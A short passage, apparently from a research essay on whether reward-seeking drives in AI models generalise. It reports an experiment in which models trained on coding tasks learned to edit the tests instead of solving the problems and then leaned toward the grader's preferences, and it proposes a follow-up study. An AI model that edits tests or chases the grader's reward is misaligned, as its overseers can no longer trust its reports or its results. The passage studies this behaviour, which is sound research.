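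Training models to cheat gives some evidence that a drive can spread. Redwood Research trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain the change. However, the training tasks and the Python problems both involved coding, so these results don't show that the drive spreads beyond it.

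A more direct experiment would vary only the number of training environments. *Physics of RL* proposes giving models a slight tendency to reason about reward, then training them on one environment or on many. If variety favours general drives, the models trained on many environments should need a weaker initial tendency for reward-seeking to become dominant. Testing the models in new environments would show whether reasoning about reward transfers better than skills specific to the training environments.
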